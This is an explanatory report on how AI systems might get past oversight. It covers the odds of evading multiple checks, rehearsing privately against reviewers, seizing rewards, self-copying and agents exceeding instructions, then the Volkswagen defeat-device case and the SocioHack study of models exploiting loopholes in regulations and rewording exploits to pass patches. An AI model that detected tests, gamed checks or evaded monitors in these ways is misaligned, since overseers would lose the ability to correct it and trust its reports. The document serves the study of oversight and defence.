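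| Arrangement | Chance that one attempt succeeds (s) | Chance of a permanent stop (d) | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent checks | 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Six independent checks | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Five checks with a shared blind spot | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Six checks with the same blind spot | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Five checks with a shared blind spot, stricter response to failure | 1% | 10% | 9% |

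The consequences of failed attempts and the independence of the checks therefore matter as much as the number of checks. A sixth reviewer adds nothing by reading the same report as the other five, but might add a great deal by visiting the site and talking to the staff.

Most organisations attach little penalty to failure. A manager who rejects a proposal usually sends it back with comments, which help the author write one that passes. Permanent stops are also rarer than they may seem. If a developer retrains a system after each incident and puts it back to work, the system gets a new series of attempts. Making every rejection final would be safer, but honest systems make mistakes too, and few companies would pay for an agent they had to scrap after its first bad suggestion.

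The calculation also treats *s* as fixed, but *s* would rise if the system learned from its failures and fall if reviewers learned from theirs.

### Does training produce systems that search this way?

Cohen distinguishes reinforcement learners, which search for whatever scores best, from imitation learners, which copy what people do. He thinks people are much better off with imitation learners, because a better one just resembles a human more closely. In the 2024 interview, he called language models an unholy hybrid. He said they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning in training. The DeepSeek model with that extra training had a higher rate of exploits, which fits Cohen's distinction. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) examines whether such training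 also leads models to find loopholes in simulated social rules.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that better search turns up more unintended solutions. A more capable system can also do more tasks properly, and cheating is less attractive when the honest route is easy. The payroll agent, for example, has little use for a hidden table of answers if it can easily repair the overtime formula. But Scientific American reports that some agents in a UK government test exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

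Developers can also choose designs that give a system less reason to look for loopholes. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and values only the reward it receives during the current session. When its human operator presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the world outside, but those effects cannot change its reward. A sealed agent is less useful commercially, however, because it cannot deal quickly with customers or markets.

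Russell's solution is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has to learn their preferences from evidence such as their choices, requests and prohibitions. Such a machine could treat a rule as evidence of its author's purpose, and a gap in the wording would then be a poor reason to defeat that purpose. Under suitable assumptions, this uncertainty also leaves the machine with no incentive to prevent people from switching it off. Russell acknowledges many open problems, including that people's actions often fail to reflect their preferences. Hanson objects that Russell is asking for a huge and expensive change to AI before anyone knows what future systems will look like.

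A safe design helps only if developers use it. Russell expects some commercial support for strict standards, because one company's failure can damage a whole industry. He is less hopeful about people who deliberately remove the safeguards, and compares the problem with malicious software, which governments have never managed to suppress.

### Can a system practise in private?

The 0.1% figure in the example depends on other people having a chance to notice each attempt. A lawyer can imagine a judge's objections before filing a case and drop the weak arguments without the judge ever hearing them. An AI system that could predict its reviewers could filter its plans the same way. If it predicted four of the five independent checks perfectly, it would submit only plans that passed those four, and one in ten of these would get past the fifth. With the same 1% chance of a permanent stop, its chance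 of ever succeeding would be about 91%. Reviewers would see few failures and might conclude that the system had few bad plans.

Training is already a form of practice, in which a system makes a vast number of attempts and each failure leads only to an adjustment. Developers can watch this practice, but they may not know which habits to look for.

An automated test gives the same answer to the same input, so a system can learn a lot by practicing on a copy. It can't realistically predict most human institutions perfectly. A journalist, for example, may publish a story because a dismissed employee happens to call that week, and a system can't reliably rehearse for that. Private practice is therefore likely to weaken automatic tests first and checks that depend on later discoveries last. This is a reason to keep some tests out of developers' training data, limit how many times a system can submit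 the same work, and have people make unannounced checks of its results.

### Does the system respond to penalties, or only its developer?

Permanently switching off a system protects people even if the system is indifferent to it, because the system can make no more attempts. Deterrence works only if the threat changes what the system does. Gervais quotes Russell's question about why a robot would care about being in prison. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same doubt about rewards, and adds that no incentive would prevent the harm that comes from an agent's inability to do an unfamiliar task.

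Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *'Hard AI Crime'* that penalties could deter an AI agent even when courts may have no guilty person to punish. Their example is a trading agent that learns to manipulate a market because its only goal is profit, although nobody who built or used it intended the crime or could have foreseen it. If the agent chose actions by their expected value, it could respond to a penalty because the penalty would lower the expected value of the crime. The agent might even respond more reliably than a person, since people often misjudge risks or act in anger.

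*Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe, sets out conditions for relying on this. It must make sense to describe the system as having preferences, the system must have some chance of being caught, and the developer must secure the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Suppose the system values behaving well at *G*, cheating successfully at *W* and getting caught at *C*, and let *p* be the chance that someone catches it. Cheating is the worse choice when (1 − p)W + pC is less than G, which means

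p > (W − G) / (W − C)

If exploiting a loophole is worth 100 to a system when it goes undetected and 0 when it is caught, and honest work is worth 20, reviewers need to catch more than 80% of attempts to make honest work the better choice. If honest work is worth 90, they need to catch just over 10%. Developers could therefore strengthen deterrence by rewarding honest work more as well as by making penalties harsher.

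Deterrence has a weakness under the same formula, because a system that counts penalties as losses gains by lowering *p*. Russell warned that strict liability would simply make Robbie act undetectably. Deterrence also requires stable preferences that somebody can identify, and today's language-model agents have no explicit list of values to which a legislature could add a fine.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law. This would help prevent theft and market manipulation, which break clear rules. It would do less to prevent Robbie's legal ways of taking advantage of strangers, unless the agent also learns to respect a law's purpose.

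### When the defenders also have AI

Hanson's best objection is that Russell seems to give only Harriet an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so cheating need not be more common than it is among intelligent human servants. Legislators also have the advantage of writing the rules, and they could ask AI systems to look for gaps in a bill before voting on it.

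This reply works best when each victim has a reason to investigate. A robot whose owner loses £10,000 will look for the culprit. A scheme that costs ten million taxpayers a penny each gives no single robot much reason to act, so a public body has to watch for it, with enough staff and computing power to keep up.

Bengio also wants AI systems to help with defence, but he notes that the defenders would first need safe, aligned AI. He is most concerned about a sudden improvement that puts one system far ahead of the others. He thinks society has a chance to adapt if capabilities grow slowly enough.

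Cohen doubts that weaker AI systems can supervise much stronger reinforcement learners. A strong enough system could seize control of the rewards and set them to the maximum for itself and its supervisors, who would only have to do nothing. Cohen doesn't apply this objection to systems that imitate people, since a chain of those would be much like an organisation of humans. Supervisors can also fail without colluding. Five AI reviewers that are copies of one model may share a blind spot, as in the 50% case above.

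Speed is another limit. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that staying in control requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. AI can help a regulator with the sensing. But if the regulator finds a loophole overnight and needs a year to change the rule, the loophole stays open for a year. Chin and colleagues think people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, although losing it at one level need not mean losing it at higher ones. For example, a company that no longer understands its payroll agent's code can still stop the payments if someone tells the finance department in time.

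## Volkswagen's emissions software: a company that beat a regulator's test

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx) in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. NOx gases contribute to ground-level ozone, and researchers link them to asthma attacks. The cars contained a "defeat device", in this case software that turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test. People designed this deception, so it isn't evidence of what an AI system would choose to do. But it is an unusually well-documented example of a capable organisation that was determined to pass a regulator's check.

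### The test and the software

To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issues its own. The manufacturer applies again each model year and submits results from a standard test. The car runs on rollers, called a dynamometer, and follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars on equal terms, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what the test will involve.

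In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for stricter American emissions limits. Supervisors realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, as Volkswagen admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department when it later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Cleaning the exhaust had drawbacks that customers would notice. On Audi's larger engine, for example, it meant using more AdBlue, a urea solution, which would have required a bigger tank, less luggage space and more frequent servicing. But a car could pass the emissions test if its exhaust was clean only while it was on the test rollers.

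The software compared the car's motion with the regulator's published test schedules. If they matched, the car ran in a mode that met the emissions limit; otherwise, it ran in a dirtier one. The hidden table in the payroll example works the same way.

Volkswagen kept improving the device. When parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. They also made it monitor the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

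EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, while the plea agreement gives about 585,000. Cars with the 2.0-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, and those with the 3.0-litre engine up to nine times. Worldwide, Volkswagen put the software in more than 11 million cars, according to Infostart's *Rekordmérető veszteséggel zárta a múlt évet a Volkswagen* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

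The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. That comes to $20 billion in the United States alone, or about $34,000 per car.

### How outsiders found it

The tests that exposed Volkswagen were meant to show European legislators that cleaner diesels were feasible, not to find fraud. European diesels were emitting more NOx on the road than in tests, so the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, planned to test diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the West Virginia University team that did the work, give its history in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. They received about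 $69,000 and had meant to test in West Virginia and Florida, but the search for suitable cars took them to southern California, where they could also use CARB's laboratory. Their research centre, CAFEE (2019), acknowledges in its slides that serendipity played a major role.

The team fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW and drove them on five routes. One route included some of the Los Angeles streets that regulators had used in the 1970s to design the official test. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. On the rollers in CARB's laboratory, the Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat a little over a third. The team also ran its portable instruments alongside the laboratory's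 equipment to check their accuracy.

The excess varied even on the road. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but its emissions fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed. A single spot check on one of those stretches would have found nothing wrong. The BMW met the limit on every route except a hilly one, so diesel technology alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

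CARB, working with the EPA, then tested the Volkswagens itself and asked the company increasingly detailed questions. Volkswagen's engineers formed a task force to answer them. In April 2014, the task force briefed a supervisor on the fines per car that Volkswagen could face if regulators discovered the device. The company blamed driving patterns and technical problems, announced a voluntary recall that December, and kept offering repairs without revealing the cause.

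The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script of what to say at the next day's meeting with CARB to hide the device. An employee at the meeting disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September, about seven years after the first of the cars were sold.

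| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First sales (2008) to road tests (spring 2013) | about 5 years |
| Road tests to public presentation (March 2014) | about 10 months |
| Presentation to admission (September 2015) | 17 months |
| Admission to first approved repair (January 2017) | 16 months |

### Why the road test worked and certification did not

Certification failed to detect the software every year from model year 2009 onwards, including once after regulators had grown suspicious. In January 2015, CARB told Volkswagen it would not approve the 2016 cars with the 3.0-litre engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The cars did contain a defeat device, which regulators announced that November after further tests.

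The road measurements succeeded because Volkswagen's software did not recognise them as a test. The researchers also did not need Volkswagen's cooperation, since anyone with access to a car could measure its exhaust. But Volkswagen's admission also took pressure from regulators, who could keep the 2016 models off the market by refusing to certify them. That power proved more useful than the certification test itself.

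This kind of independent measurement is harder to arrange for AI. NOx is a physical quantity with a legal limit, but there is no agreed unit for measuring an AI agent's safety. Outside researchers can often use a released model without special permission, but they usually need the developer's help to see a model's internal reasoning or test it before release. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol depended on such access.

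Monitoring what agents do in ordinary use and comparing it with their behaviour in evaluations would be closer to the road test. A large difference would be a warning even if nobody yet knew its cause, as the Jetta's results were in 2013. The comparison would work less well for a system that misbehaved only when rare opportunities arose, because months of ordinary use might include none.

### Did the repair hold?

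One week after its public notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. In a letter to Volkswagen that November, CARB (2015) described a similar assessment of all light- and medium-duty vehicles. Carder and colleagues suggested using "surprise" driving schedules, or changing the schedules periodically, so that manufacturers could not program cars to recognise them. The American settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating.

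Testing under the added scrutiny soon found evidence of defeat devices in the 3.0-litre cars, as CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* announced on 2 November 2015. Volkswagen denied it that day, but Audi admitted it on 19 November and made further admissions in 2016. The West Virginia researchers later tested five Fiat Chrysler diesels on the road and in the laboratory, as Besch, Chalagalla and Carder describe in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*.

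Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add road tests to vehicle approval. Nearly all the organisations that supplied European data for ICCT (2014), which analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, belonged to that group. But better tests do not prove that the cheating has stopped. ICCT (2020) said that researchers still needed more road data to rule out undiscovered defeat devices, among other things.

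Repairing the cars took longer than changing the tests. The EPA and CARB rejected Volkswagen's first repair proposal in January 2016 and another, for Passats with manual gearboxes, in September 2017. They were still approving repairs in July 2018. The settlements included nearly $3 billion for environmental projects, but repairing the cars could not undo the harm to people who had already breathed the exhaust.

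Volkswagen had also used defeat devices before. Carder and colleagues note that the EPA sued over defeat devices in four 1973 models, and that Volkswagen settled the case in 1974 for $120,000. That penalty did not deter the company permanently. The later penalty was far larger, but its lasting effect is harder to judge, because a successful defeat device would hide a car's excess emissions during testing.

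### Are companies proof that society can contain AI?

Large companies can do things that no individual could, and societies have mostly learned to live with them. Hanson thinks this should reassure people about AI. In *AI Risk Again*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls large organisations "super-intelligences" compared with individual humans. He says their leaders use their positions to enrich themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, but competition keeps the losses tolerable. He thinks people could tolerate losses two or four times as large with AI, because they would share in a much richer economy.

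Hanson's Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), predicts "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply competing AIs, and law and competition push these suppliers to make their AIs behave. His older post, *Prefer Law to Values*, compares the long-term future to retiring abroad. Retirees can live comfortably among neighbours with strange values if the neighbours respect their property. Hanson hopes that robots will keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people.

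The Volkswagen case supports part of this argument. One of the world's largest carmakers was eventually prosecuted, pleaded guilty and paid fines. But Hanson also argues that a misaligned AI mostly harms its makers and their customers, which gives them a reason to test it. Much of the harm from the diesels fell on anyone who breathed the exhaust, and most buyers had no reason to complain before the exposure. Hanson accepts that competition sometimes leads companies to pollute or to cheat in ways customers cannot see, but he considers such cases rare, though nobody can count the undiscovered ones. He would extend liability to cover harm to outsiders, perhaps with compulsory insurance. But Volkswagen already faced large fines, and its supervisors responded to the 2014 briefing by continuing to hide the device.

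Bengio draws the opposite lesson from companies' loopholes and lobbying. His FAQ cites Russell's example of fossil-fuel companies, which he says deceived humanity for decades in pursuit of profit. Volkswagen is a weaker example of this because the law already banned defeat devices and the loophole was in the test. A broad ban, like the anti-avoidance rules in tax law, still depends on somebody finding the violation.

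Whether companies are a good guide to AI depends partly on how much more capable AI becomes than the people overseeing it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that our ability to control groups of humans tells us very little about controlling a far more intelligent AI. Volkswagen had more engineers than the West Virginia team, but they understood exhaust gas no better. Hanson thinks it very unlikely that one AI venture will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and his argument is much weaker if one does.

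The comparison is more useful for the AI agents of the next few years, although they differ from companies in several ways.

An AI agent can work much faster than Volkswagen's engineers did. They explained the failing parts to their supervisors in July 2012 and got approval for the steering-wheel feature about nine months later, in April 2013. An AI agent can revise a program and rerun an automatic test in minutes. It could make a very large number of attempts in the 17 months between the public presentation and Volkswagen's admission, which matters if failed attempts carry no penalty.

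Copying software helps both those who evade oversight and those who enforce it. Volkswagen could install its device in hundreds of thousands of cars at almost no extra cost, but this also meant that testing two cars revealed a problem with the whole fleet. Similarly, a fault that testers find in one copy of an AI model probably exists in the others. Unlike a car, however, an AI model might be able to copy itself elsewhere to avoid inspection. Bengio lists the ease of copying software among the reasons people might not be able to just unplug a dangerous AI.

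A company's employees can also report wrongdoing, though at Volkswagen this check was slow. Employees objected to the device in 2006 and again when engineers proposed the steering-wheel feature. Supervisors overruled them, and nobody told American regulators until August 2015, when the regulators were already close to working it out. Some employees then destroyed documents. An AI agent doing the same work alone has no colleagues who might object or report it. But if its developer keeps the logs and the agent cannot alter them, the record may be more complete, and investigators may learn more from it than they could from Volkswagen's engineers.

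Penalties are the hardest part of the comparison to apply to AI. Volkswagen had billions of dollars to lose and a market it wanted to stay in. An AI agent usually has neither, so courts have to pursue its developer or user. Prison sentences can also take years. American prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017, but believed that five of them were in Germany. Infostart reports that courts sentenced several former managers to prison years after the scandal. In October 2026, a German court was still dealing with Volkswagen's claim against the former Audi chief Rupert Stadler. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026) reports that under a deal he was to pay €4.1 million towards about €300 million of damage attributed to him, but that the court invalidated the shareholders' approval of the deal.

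Volkswagen also needed regulators' permission to sell its cars. The article *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* points out that Hanson's argument assumes AI systems will follow the existing legal order instead of bypassing it. Governments could require approval before a developer can sell AI services, and a developer with paying customers would have a strong reason to cooperate. This requirement would give governments much less control over an agent that someone was already running on private computers.

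## SocioHack: language models find loopholes in real regulations

Volkswagen's engineers set out to deceive a regulator, but an AI system might also get round a rule without being asked to, simply because doing so scores well. Wei Liu of King's College London and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026). They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments with rules to follow and points to earn, and trained a language model to score well in them. In the environments based on real rules, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes.

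### How the experiment works

Liu and colleagues based 32 of the environments on real rules that institutions had amended after people exploited them. They removed the amendments from the text the model would read and kept them as an answer key. The rules include laws on insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, as well as private rules such as an airline's ticket conditions and basketball's salary cap.

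The other 40 environments have planted loopholes. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 20 synthetic environments around common weaknesses, such as a threshold that people can stay just below, and human annotators checked them. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each one as fiction. It kept the rules and the flaw but changed the setting, for example to a magical academy, so a model can't solve the fictional version just by remembering a real scandal.

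Each training round has five steps:

1. The model, a fairly small one called Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring guide and writes six plans. In the airline environment, for example, it plays a traveller who earns points for arriving cheaply. Nothing in its instructions asks for loopholes.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matches each plan to actions on a fixed list, predicts their results from written assumptions and adds up the points. The first model never sees the list or the assumptions.
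3. A plan that breaks the current rules earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write plans like those that earned above-average rewards.
5. Gemini writes a patch for each successful exploit, meaning a new rule that should close the loophole. The patches join the rules for the next round.

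The extra reward for beating the best score encourages further searching after the model finds a good plan. The main runs lasted ten rounds, which allowed 60 plans per environment.

### What training added

Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three ways of using the same model without training, allowing each the same number of plans. The table shows recall, the percentage of known amendments for which at least one plan exploited the loophole the amendment closes.

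| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Writing all the plans at once | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with a growing list of patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combining and mutating the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

On the historical rules, the trained model scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the untrained model did when it wrote all its plans at once. With only 32 environments, some of that difference could be chance. The trained model did not score highest on either set of planted loopholes, and on the fictional set it scored 8.5 points lower than the untrained model writing all its plans at once. The model therefore had most of the ability before training. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning creates the behaviour, but it is not reassuring, because asking an ordinary model to maximise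 a score was enough to produce most of it.

Recall probably understates the effect of training. In a social-media environment, the trained model's best score was 25 times the best score from repeated prompting. A model trained only on the historical rules also did better on the planted loopholes than models trained directly on them. Its lead was more than 15 points, though that figure comes from the best of several saved versions. This suggests that the model had learned something general about searching rules for gaps.

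Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four other models from the Qwen and Gemma families, which rediscovered between 46.25% and 51.88% of the historical loopholes. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one model. The results include no untrained versions of these four models, so they don't show how much the training contributed.

### What counts as finding a loophole

The trained model also had the highest precision, at 90.85%, compared with 78.73% to 84.34% for the untrained methods. Precision is the share of a method's successful strategies that matched a known amendment, and it doesn't measure how many would work in practice.

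Strategies that matched no amendment lower the precision score, but Liu and colleagues also count them as possible new loopholes. After they removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the trained model's strategies on the historical rules fell into this group. Some may be wrong, and Liu and colleagues say human experts would have to check them before anyone acted on them.

In the airline environment, a single plan that combined several well-known fare tricks matched nine of the ten amendments. Across the historical environments, the first successful strategy matched 44.37% of the amendments on average, nearly three-quarters as many as the trained model eventually matched. A broad plan that mentions several weak points may therefore earn credit for loopholes that would be hard to exploit together. The number of matches also varies between runs. A much longer run on the same airline rules recorded 65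 loopholes but matched only seven amendments.

Gemini judged which strategies matched which amendments. In a sample of 100 pairs, its judgment agreed with the human verdict on 93. The two people who first labelled the pairs agreed on only 83, and a third person settled the rest, so it is not always clear whether a strategy matches an amendment. Gemini was less reliable at reading plans during training. When it recorded at least one action from a plan, both human checkers accepted its reading in 74% of cases.

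The model may also have learned to write plans that Gemini scores highly instead of finding gaps in the rules. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the model which of two plans Gemini would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is some evidence against the worry, but training can teach a model to write high-scoring plans without teaching it to predict scores when asked.

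### Safeguards inside the model

The model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked it outright to hack a system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused to maximise a score under the same rules, even though the resulting plans exploited loopholes. A filter that looks for harmful requests has little to detect when a user asks only for the highest score.

When the researchers asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It did better with plans that used openly legal or ethical language and missed many that relied on procedural ambiguity.

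Harsher penalties also had little effect. The scoring guides deduct points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points if a platform suspends the user's account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from zero to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but the model still found most of the loopholes, probably because a penalty applies only when a plan triggers the bad outcome, and a plan that satisfies the written rules seldom does. In the deterrence formula discussed earlier, larger penalties also have little effect when the chance of being caught is close to zero.

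The researchers then tried changing the training itself in three environments, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. The most effective change, which made the model's writing less varied, lowered average recall from 0.70 to 0.57. If each environment has ten amendments, as the rounded scores suggest, that is a difference of four loopholes out of 30. Other adjustments, such as keeping the model close to its original version, gave averages from 0.63 to 0.73. Differences that small could easily be noise. Liu and colleagues did not test human review or monitoring after deployment, and they say their results do not rule out an effective defence.

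### A hundred rounds of patching

Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five historical environments to see whether patches would eventually close every loophole. New loopholes kept accumulating to the end.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Plans still passing in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
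| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit-card rewards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Patching achieved something, although the count of loopholes makes it look futile. The other columns show that the best scores mostly came early, and that by the last round no plan passed in four of the five environments. A real regulator that reduced the gains from avoidance this much might reasonably consider its patches a success.

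Liu and colleagues conclude from the text of the later plans that many patches blocked the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the model kept the mechanism and described it in language that sounded more compliant. In the payroll example, this would be like banning tables of expected answers and then finding the same answers stored as a formula. The later plans earned less, but they would be harder to catch for an inspector who mainly looked for the vocabulary of known abuses.

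Gemini, the simulated regulator, had an advantage over real ones because it saw every successful exploit and patched it before the next round. American regulators took seven years to expose Volkswagen. But Gemini could only add rules one at a time, and unlike real regulators, it couldn't interview anyone, demand documents or apply a broad standard that forbids defeating a law's purpose.

### Drug patents and the order of the reforms

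The drug-patent environment is based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law that governs how cheaper generic drugs reach the market. When a generic manufacturer challenges a patent and the brand-name company sues, the law can delay approval of the generic for 30 months. Brand-name companies found ways to obtain more than one delay, until Congress limited them to one per generic application in 2003. Some also paid generic manufacturers to settle patent disputes and stay off the market for a time. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* that these settlements could face antitrust scrutiny.

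The simulated patches came in the same order. The first closed the loophole that allowed repeated delays, and the next ones limited settlements in which companies paid to delay generics. Later patches capped the number of lawsuits per drug and restricted "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly changed drug to keep generics out. Members of Congress had proposed restrictions on such tactics, but Congress had not passed them when Liu and colleagues wrote.

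The match is striking, but it has several possible ordinary explanations. Two enacted reforms would fall in the right order by chance half the time, and all three groups would one time in six. Liu and colleagues describe the match as a tendency and give the timeline for only one of their 32 historical environments.

Another possible explanation is that the model remembered the loopholes from its training data. Lawyers, journalists and politicians have written about them for years, and a model may first produce the one it has read about most. The proposals that Congress has not passed are also public. The timeline compares the real reforms with patches that Gemini wrote, so knowledge of the reforms could have entered the comparison through either model.

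The fictional environments disguise the institutions, so they better test whether a model is relying on memory. The untrained model found 60.60% of the loopholes in them, a higher share than on the historical rules, so it cannot have relied entirely on recalling famous cases. However, the designers planted a flaw in each fictional environment for a model to find, while real rules may have unintended gaps that don't resemble a common type.

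### What no court examined

SocioHack counts a plan as complying with the rules if Gemini classifies it as compliant. No judge, regulator or opposing lawyer reviews it. Part of the airline plan targeted the software airlines use to spot passengers who skip flights, which looks more like avoiding detection than finding a gap in a rule.

*AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law. As far as the researchers know, nobody had recorded these before, so the models are less likely to have recalled them from training data than in SocioHack. Courts can reject an interpretation that defeats a law's purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that courts stop most exploits this way. But they think legal systems have also depended on such gaps rarely being found, and that AI could change this.

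Interpretation works less well against a flaw that takes effect before anyone can bring a case. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) defines a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption at once and takes weeks or months to repair. The term comes from software, where a zero-day is a flaw that leaves the developer no time to prepare a fix. The paper's main example is from 2017, when Australian politicians discovered that a clause in the 1901 constitution disqualified those who also held another country's citizenship. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government's majority was at risk, and the crisis lasted about 18 months. People found that flaw without AI, and Australia got through it, but several such discoveries at once could leave a government with little time for anything else.

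SocioHack is good evidence that a model rewarded only for a score can produce plans that exploit known weaknesses in written rules, and may do so without triggering a refusal. Its percentages do not estimate how many loopholes an AI system could use successfully against a real institution. The real figure could be lower, because courts would reject some of the plans, or higher, because stronger models were available. Liu told the journal *Science* that the team used a relatively weak model because of cost, as ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026) reports.

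### Earlier searches for tax and legal loopholes

Researchers were using computers to look for tax loopholes well before SocioHack. Some translated parts of the law into code and let simulated taxpayers try different combinations of transactions. This works only for the sections they translated, and translating even a few takes a lot of effort.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax schemes, most of them from the tax authority's public register, and spent at least nine hours of expert time on each. They then gave two models the relevant legal text directly, along with a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a complete scheme. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and seven of those from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new.

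Those rates are much lower than SocioHack's, and the marking was stricter. A scheme had to work legally under the tax authorities supplied to the model, meet the taxpayer's goal and make basic commercial sense, while a SocioHack plan only had to target the same weakness as an amendment. Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that memory played a limited part in their results, because models that remembered the schemes could have repeated them. Memory may have mattered more in SocioHack, because Liu and colleagues drew their historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, whereas the tax authority deliberately leaves out details that would help people copy a scheme.

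The tax study also distinguishes between schemes that would hold up in court and schemes that only have a "reasonable basis" in law, while SocioHack treats the two standards as one. In the United States, a taxpayer who discloses a scheme may avoid penalties if it has a reasonable basis, even if a court would reject it. Such a scheme can still save the taxpayer money, because the tax authority may never challenge it. An AI system that could find a great many such arguments would not need them to win in court if nobody had time to contest them.

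Models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could not work. OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of the altered schemes viable, and Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 viable. These models would give a lot of bad advice to someone trying to avoid tax and many false alarms to a regulator looking for loopholes.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) examined a simpler kind of loophole, in which a model receives an ambiguous instruction that conflicts with its goal. The researchers avoided high-stakes scenarios, such as a patient needing medical care, because safety training might change the model's behaviour in them. A model's willingness to use a loophole may therefore depend on how harmful the result appears, which is consistent with SocioHack's refusal results.

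### Auditing a rule before it takes effect

Yulan He, who co-wrote SocioHack, told *Science* that governments could use the same search to audit a regulation before they adopt it. A legislature could turn a draft into a simulated environment, train a model to score well in it, and have lawyers examine the plans. Liu and colleagues point out that their method recovered more than half of the historical amendments, which were often adopted only after people had exploited the loopholes. But those loopholes were already known, so the figure does not show how well the method would work on a new law.

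Sadler and Sherburn came closer to testing an audit. They asked lawyers to plant serious flaws in existing statutes through small, plausible-looking changes, such as slightly narrowing a definition. They then told six models to review the altered text as if working for the office that drafts Australia's legislation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw 10% of the time (±13.5 points), and the others scored between about 2% and 7%. Models got credit only for finding the planted flaw, not for noticing a different gap. The models date from the first half of 2025 and are well out of date, but the result still suggests that finding a particular hidden flaw is much harder than producing plans that match one of several known flaws.

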